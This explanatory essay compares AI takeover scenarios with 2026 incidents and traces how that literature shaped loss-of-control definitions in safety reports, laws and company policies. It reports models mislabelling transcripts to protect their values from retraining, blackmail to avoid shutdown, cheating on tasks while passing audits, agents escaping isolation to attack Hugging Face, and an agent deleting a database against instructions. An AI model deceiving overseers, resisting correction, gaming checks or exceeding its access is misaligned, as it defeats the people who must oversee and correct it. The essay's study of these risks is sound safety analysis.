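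A second experiment is more directly relevant to takeover because it concerns how AI systems influence the training of later ones. Claude models read transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview that developers would use transcripts with this label to train the refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When they told it that the other label would have this effect, it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

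The models in the experiment were often willing to falsify a measurement to protect values they approved of. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* does something similar on a far larger scale when it designs its successor. Christiano's repairs story also relies on AI watchdogs whose reports people can't trust. But the models in the experiment were defending refusals to help with mass surveillance or to cause distress in AI systems. They were not seeking power, and many wrote down exactly what they were doing. The result shows that a model can act on a preference about future training, but not that models have the long-term, hidden ambitions of Carlsmith's schemers.

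### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it believed it had isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

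This was a warning shot by most definitions, because systems pursuing something their developer had not intended carried out a real attack on another company, and people were able to stop it. It counts against Soares's expectation that few systems would be capable of serious harm but weak enough to contain.

The July agents appear to have been closer to reward-seekers than to schemers, but they still cooperated in large numbers, so developers can't assume a system is safe just because it has no long-term plan. The agents also got around their isolation. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain regains control after it cuts the link between copies of Agent-4, but the July agents' behavior suggests that this step could be much harder than it looks.

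### Pauses under competition

The companies responded more forcefully than most of the slow scenarios assume. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in August it restricted its Astra model. Its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and much of that growth came after the incident. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and it paused its riskier training for several weeks.

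In September, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

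But the pauses were short, and each company decided on its own when to end them. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary subscribers. The same blogger, thezvi, found that it often pursued what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted, and judged it "pretty misaligned" (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is one reviewer's impression, not a controlled test, but it gives no sign that OpenAI had solved the general problem before it resumed releases.

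Competitive pressure is also visible in company policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition may seldom hold, since the leading models are so close together. Anthropic's summer pause shows that the company would still stop some work voluntarily, but it delayed only part of its training for a few weeks, which is much less than the old pledge implied.

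Leaders of the same companies have asked for a slowdown while their research accelerated. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary restraint and mandatory safety rules on the day the company announced that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its researchers worked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own appeal in September, while METR was measuring the doubled pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Several rival companies supported Amodei's appeal, but President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. These positions needn't be hypocritical, because a company that wants everyone to slow down may still lose by slowing down alone, as the boards in Critch's story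 found.

Warning thresholds haven't provided a clear signal either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought later evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A company under pressure can easily conclude that it hasn't crossed a threshold if even careful reviewers can disagree about it.

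### Which scenario comes closest?

No scenario predicted this whole mixture. Christiano's repairs story comes closest to how people have responded, since people in it also patch each recognisable failure and keep deploying AI. But the story is set in an economy that AI already runs, while the failures of 2026 happened mostly in tests and training.

*AI 2027* did better on speed, secrecy and the importance of automated research. It also anticipated that a leading company would have to decide whether to continue with a system it had reason to distrust. In the story, the public learns of the danger from a leaked memo, whereas in reality the victim of an attack reported it before the developer knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI also shelved a model, even though a rival was at least as close behind as DeepCent is in the story.

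Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI waits for a treacherous turn, has the least support so far. The July agents attacked when they had no prospect of lasting control, as Sotala thought weak systems might. This is only limited reassurance, since a system that waited would have left no incident to study.

The policy lesson depends on whether the pauses were an adequate response. Carlsmith expected frightening incidents to bring some correction, and they did. Martin's slow scenarios require people to fail to respond adequately, and a pause that lasts for weeks and leaves the competition in place could still be inadequate. A good test would be whether companies accept a longer and more expensive delay after the next incident, or have come to treat such incidents as routine.

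### Do the fixes last?

Developers have corrected many specific failures. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues found that models from several companies would blackmail a simulated user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and changed the training tasks before continuing.

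The mislabelling experiment shows that a fix can work well but still have limits. When the researchers defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label, which is much safer than lying. When they instead kept the looser definition but gave the models an explicit option to decline, several Claude models still chose the wrong label in some cases, including Sonnet 4.6, which did so 26.7% of the time.

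These successes concern failures that somebody had already found. Lynch and colleagues found new kinds of failure after the improvement on blackmail. This could mean that training had mostly removed the known examples. It could also mean that a better-behaved model still had a few rare faults and skilled researchers spent months looking for them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing both how many new failures there were and how hard they were to find.

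Independent searches could help estimate how many kinds of failure a model has. Suppose two teams each find 20 kinds in the same model. If 16 are on both lists, a standard estimate puts the total at 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, so the teams have found nearly all of them. If only two are on both lists, the estimate is 200. The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. That assumption fails most dangerously when a system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because both teams could miss the same failures and the estimate would then be too low.

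An experiment by Anthropic illustrates the same difficulty. The company trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and did so 97% of the time on impossible tasks. When there was no reward to pursue, it behaved much like an ordinary model, and its overall grade in Anthropic's automated alignment audit improved slightly. The researchers knew to look for cheating because they had deliberately trained the model on tasks that allowed it.

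## How did these works influence later writing on risk?

Researchers test AI systems for deception and resistance to shutdown partly because earlier writers argued that these behaviors would matter. Worries about loss of control were one reason companies and outside teams began running such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments.

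It is harder to tell which writers deserve the credit. Alan Turing, Good and Norbert Wiener all worried about losing control of machines long before anyone wrote about Clippy or Agent-4, so two recent works can be similar even if neither influenced the other. Citations, borrowed definitions and people who worked on both are better evidence of influence than similarity is.

### From threat models to tests

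The clearest influence is on the assessment by Uuk and colleagues, who took their eight properties from works that set out threat models, meaning accounts of how a harm could come about. These works included Cotra's story about Alex, Carlsmith's and Dung's arguments, and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues on how modern training could produce power-seeking systems.

They acknowledge some of these influences explicitly. They cite Cotra and Ngo for situational awareness, which Alex needs to play the training game, and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis to explain why self-preservation matters. They cite researchers other than Carlsmith for the definition of strategic deception, although his schemers engage in it.

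They do not include Christiano's or Critch's stories among the threat models they describe, partly because they considered only systems that seek power without anyone intending it, which rules out most of the Production Web. Christiano's influence is easier to document in work that compares scenarios. The 2020 survey of researchers offered both parts of *What failure looks like* as answers, and five of the seven stories in Clarke and Martin's comparison are by Christiano or Critch.

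This division probably exists because a laboratory can test whether one model lies about its work, but not whether competition will lead company boards to stop meeting.

### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It distinguished two kinds:

- In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose choices are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or they stop checking because they trust the systems.
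- In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

Someone might also cause the active kind on purpose, by instructing a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, perhaps because they believe machines should take humanity's place. Sotala had listed a similar motive among the reasons people might release an AI.

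The passive kind sounds much like Christiano's Part I. The report's explanation, that companies delegate more than they would like in order to keep up with competitors, is also Critch's. But the report traces the concern partly to research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which is a separate source for much the same idea. The report also mentions "decisive" and "accumulative" scenarios. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* uses the same pair of terms, which is a stronger sign of borrowing.

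Most of the chapter was about active loss of control, because researchers had discussed it more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) moved passive loss of control to a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy for a partial discussion. It also changed the definition of loss of control. Regaining control now has to be "either extremely costly or impossible", so an event that people could reverse at enormous expense clearly counts.

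The 2026 edition also added the condition that, besides the necessary abilities and a tendency to use them, a system needs a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it is allowed to do. Stix and colleagues had proposed limits on nearly the same factors a few months earlier.

Other researchers adopted these definitions. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference, explicitly builds on the 2025 report. Its definition of loss of control is almost the same and includes "passively ceding control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording and adds that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems. In *AI Loss of Control Incident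 Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) used the International Report's new wording to classify incidents by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and argued that the second kind requires investment in resilience now.

The same people often worked on several of these documents. Bengio helped plan the Singapore conference, as did Stuart Russell, who had written the TASRA classification with Critch. Sören Mindermann, one of Ngo's co-authors, coordinated writing for *The Singapore Consensus* and also worked on the International Report. Some of the people involved therefore knew the takeover literature, though this doesn't show that any particular passage came from it.

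The structured methods probably have a common source outside AI. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends scenario analysis, probabilistic risk assessment and causal mapping, and cites their use in fields such as nuclear safety and aviation. Barrett and Baum borrowed from the same engineering tradition, so the official documents could easily have looked the same without their fault tree.

### Planning for an emergency

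The research organisation RAND treated loss of control as an emergency that governments should prepare for. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) named deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs, all of which are also on Uuk's list of properties. They found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They also warned that containment could fail if a system gained significant resources before anyone noticed, which is how both Bostrom's superintelligence and Sable succeed. Their recommendations include a shared definition, mandatory reporting and regular exercises.

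RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players formed a simulated committee of senior American security officials and recommended a response. The exercise resembles the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, but governments have used crisis games for decades, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

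By 2026, standard lists of AI dangers included loss of control. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) listed it alongside cyberattacks and the misuse of biological weapons when they asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures.

### What the laws count as loss of control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies covered by the code have to assess and mitigate this risk. The code lists deception, "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour" among its possible sources. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot has reasons to resist changes to its goals and to seek power. The code therefore uses the vocabulary of the takeover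 literature, although the definition alone doesn't show how that vocabulary got there.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define "loss of control."

The American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are. The bill's definition of these scenarios, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, lists seven kinds of behaviour joined by "or". They include operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators" and subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The last is unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, but the requirement of harm doesn't clearly apply to the other six.

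The table applies these definitions, and Clarke and Martin's definition of takeover, literally to three cases. The first is the coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions. The second is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In the third, people permanently hand most decisions to obedient AI systems whose reasoning they can't follow.

| Definition | Deleted database | July attack | Obedient systems decide |
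|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover (Clarke and Martin) | No | No | Only if the systems' goals are undesirable |
| 2025 *International AI Safety Report* | No | No, since OpenAI regained control | Yes, as passive loss of control |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguable | Arguable | Not while people can still redirect or stop them |
| SB 53 | Only if it injures or kills someone | Only if it injures or kills someone | Only if it injures or kills someone |
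| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Not if the systems follow their instructions and rules |

The change from "takeover" to "loss of control" made the subject easier to regulate. A company can report an agent that got past its restrictions, whereas a report of a permanent takeover would come too late to be useful. The new term also removes the need to show that an AI system gained power.

But the wider term can cause confusion about probability. Carlsmith's original 5% estimate was for the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity by 2070. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal wording, loss of control has already happened many times. A politician who hears that loss of control is common, and then that it could cause extinction, may not realise that the two claims are about very different events. Chin and colleagues observe that discussions of AI loss of control are still typically about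 takeover by capable, misaligned systems, so the term often keeps its older, narrower meaning.

### Inside the companies

Company policies mostly use the part of the literature that is easiest to test. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers abilities that could help a system "undermine human control", and OpenAI has discussed loss of control in the documents published with its new models, according to Stix and colleagues. Before releasing its o1 models in 2024, OpenAI ran or commissioned tests for all ten abilities that the first *International AI Safety Report* associated with loss of control. One outside group reported that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, in which a system evades oversight to pursue a goal. By early 2026, most leading developers were testing new models for at least some of these abilities.

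Of these policies, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research most closely matches a particular scenario, because it concerns the step that begins an intelligence explosion. Such a policy can be useful even to someone who doubts the rest of Bostrom's story, since much faster research would leave less time to test each new model.

Some of the scenario writers have also worked in or alongside AI companies. Kokotajlo wrote detailed internal reports at OpenAI about how the race to build human-level AI might unfold, and Cotra now works at METR. They brought their ideas into organizations where people make decisions about AI, but there is little public evidence of what those people did with the ideas.

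### How the press and politicians received AI 2027

*AI 2027* reached a general audience in the week of its release through a New York Times column, which The Star also ran on 4 April 2025 as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*. Ali Farhadi, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the columnist that the forecast didn't seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". The columnist doubted that superhuman coding ability would automatically bring the other skills the scenario depends on, and worried that a dramatic plot could make people overlook duller futures in which AI mostly behaves well. He still thought the exercise was worth doing.

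In May 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told another New York Times columnist, Ross Douthat, that he had read the scenario. This is weak evidence that it influenced policy, and President Trump later opposed Amodei's appeal for a slowdown.

Public calls for caution are also difficult to trace to any one story. In 2023, several hundred researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and loss of control was among their concerns. An open letter that year asked for a six-month pause in AI experiments, but the pause didn't happen. The appeals of September 2026 followed real attacks by the companies' own systems. Someone could have supported a slowdown then without having read a takeover scenario, so the appeals are not good evidence that the scenarios persuaded anyone.

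### Did the literature do harm?

One criticism is that stories warning about superintelligence encourage a race to build it. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country or company to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They largely agree with people who fear extinction about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but disagree mainly about whether its builders can control it. A general who accepts Bostrom's argument about the power of superintelligence, but expects engineers to solve the control problem, therefore has a reason to build it quickly.

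Amadori and colleagues don't blame takeover scenarios for this doctrine, and governments have obvious military and economic reasons to want the best AI. The criticism also fits some stories much better than others. In the Production Web, nobody gains from winning. *AI 2027* is more ambiguous, because the slowdown ending could encourage a reader who wants America to win the race, despite the authors' disclaimer.

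Other critics think the literature draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected in 2023 that the letter calling for a pause focused on hypothetical risks while companies exploited workers, took people's data and accumulated power.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, headlines about catastrophic AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public's attention but weaker evidence about research money and officials' time, which are limited in a way that concern is not.

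Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to take resources from risks with stronger evidence. They note that some tests are useful for both kinds of risk. For example, a test of how well a system persuades people is relevant whether the system or a criminal chooses the message.

The critics have a stronger case when they question priorities within the field. Passive loss of control is the kind closest to present experience, since people already accept automated recommendations without checking them. But it had been studied particularly little when the first *International AI Safety Report* appeared, and Uuk's assessment of the evidence left it out.
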